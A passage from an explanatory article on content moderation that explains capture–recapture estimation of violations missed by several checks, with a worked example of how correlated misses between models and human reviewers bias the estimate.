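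An operator whose large model comes from OpenAI might therefore catch fewer shared mistakes by adding CoPE than CoPE's different base model suggests. CoPE's developers have also tested it only in English. Before relying on any third model, the operator should test it on planted violations that both existing models missed and count how many it catches.

### Estimating what every check missed

Capture–recapture estimation uses the overlap between two checks to estimate how many violations neither found. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries the mark. For two checks A and B on the same messages, the formula is

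estimated total = found by A × found by B / found by both

If B finds 60% of the violations that A found, and those violations are no easier for B to find than the rest, B has presumably found 60% of all violations. Dividing the number B found by 0.6 then gives the total.

The independence assumption usually fails in moderation, because every model finds disguised violations harder to catch than plainly worded ones. Suppose a sample contains 100 violations that the fast classifier cleared, half of them plain and half disguised. The large model and a third model both read the sample, and people confirm the violations the models find.

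| | Plain | Disguised | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by the large model | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Found by the third model | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Found by both | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| Capture–recapture estimate | 50 | 50 | 67 |

Together the two models find 63 different violations and miss 37. The overall estimate of 67 implies that they miss only four. The estimate is too low because the models tend to find the same violations. This positive correlation increases the number found by both, which is the denominator of the formula.

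Estimating plain and disguised violations separately gives the right total in this example. However, the operator would have to tell the two groups apart, and the estimate for disguised violations depends on a single violation that both models found. If there had been two such violations, the estimate would have been 25 instead of 50.

With a third check, a statistician can estimate how strongly each pair of checks is correlated, but must still make an assumption about violations that all three miss. If none of the checks can recognise the coded offers, the estimate would be the same whether the sample contained 10 of them or 10,000.

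Negative correlation makes the estimate too high instead. If users mostly report scams that look harmless as text, while the large model mostly catches obvious abuse, the overlap will be small. The two checks must also cover the same messages. Users can report any of the 9.5 million cleared messages, but the large model audits only 20,000, so the operator should count only reports about audited messages.

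Human confirmation can introduce correlated errors of its own. If reviewers don't understand the sellers' code, they will dismiss the coded offers as harmless, whether a model flagged them, a user reported them or a random sample included them. Having a specialist in account fraud reread some of the dismissed cases would test for this, because the specialist may recognise offers that the models and the regular reviewers missed.
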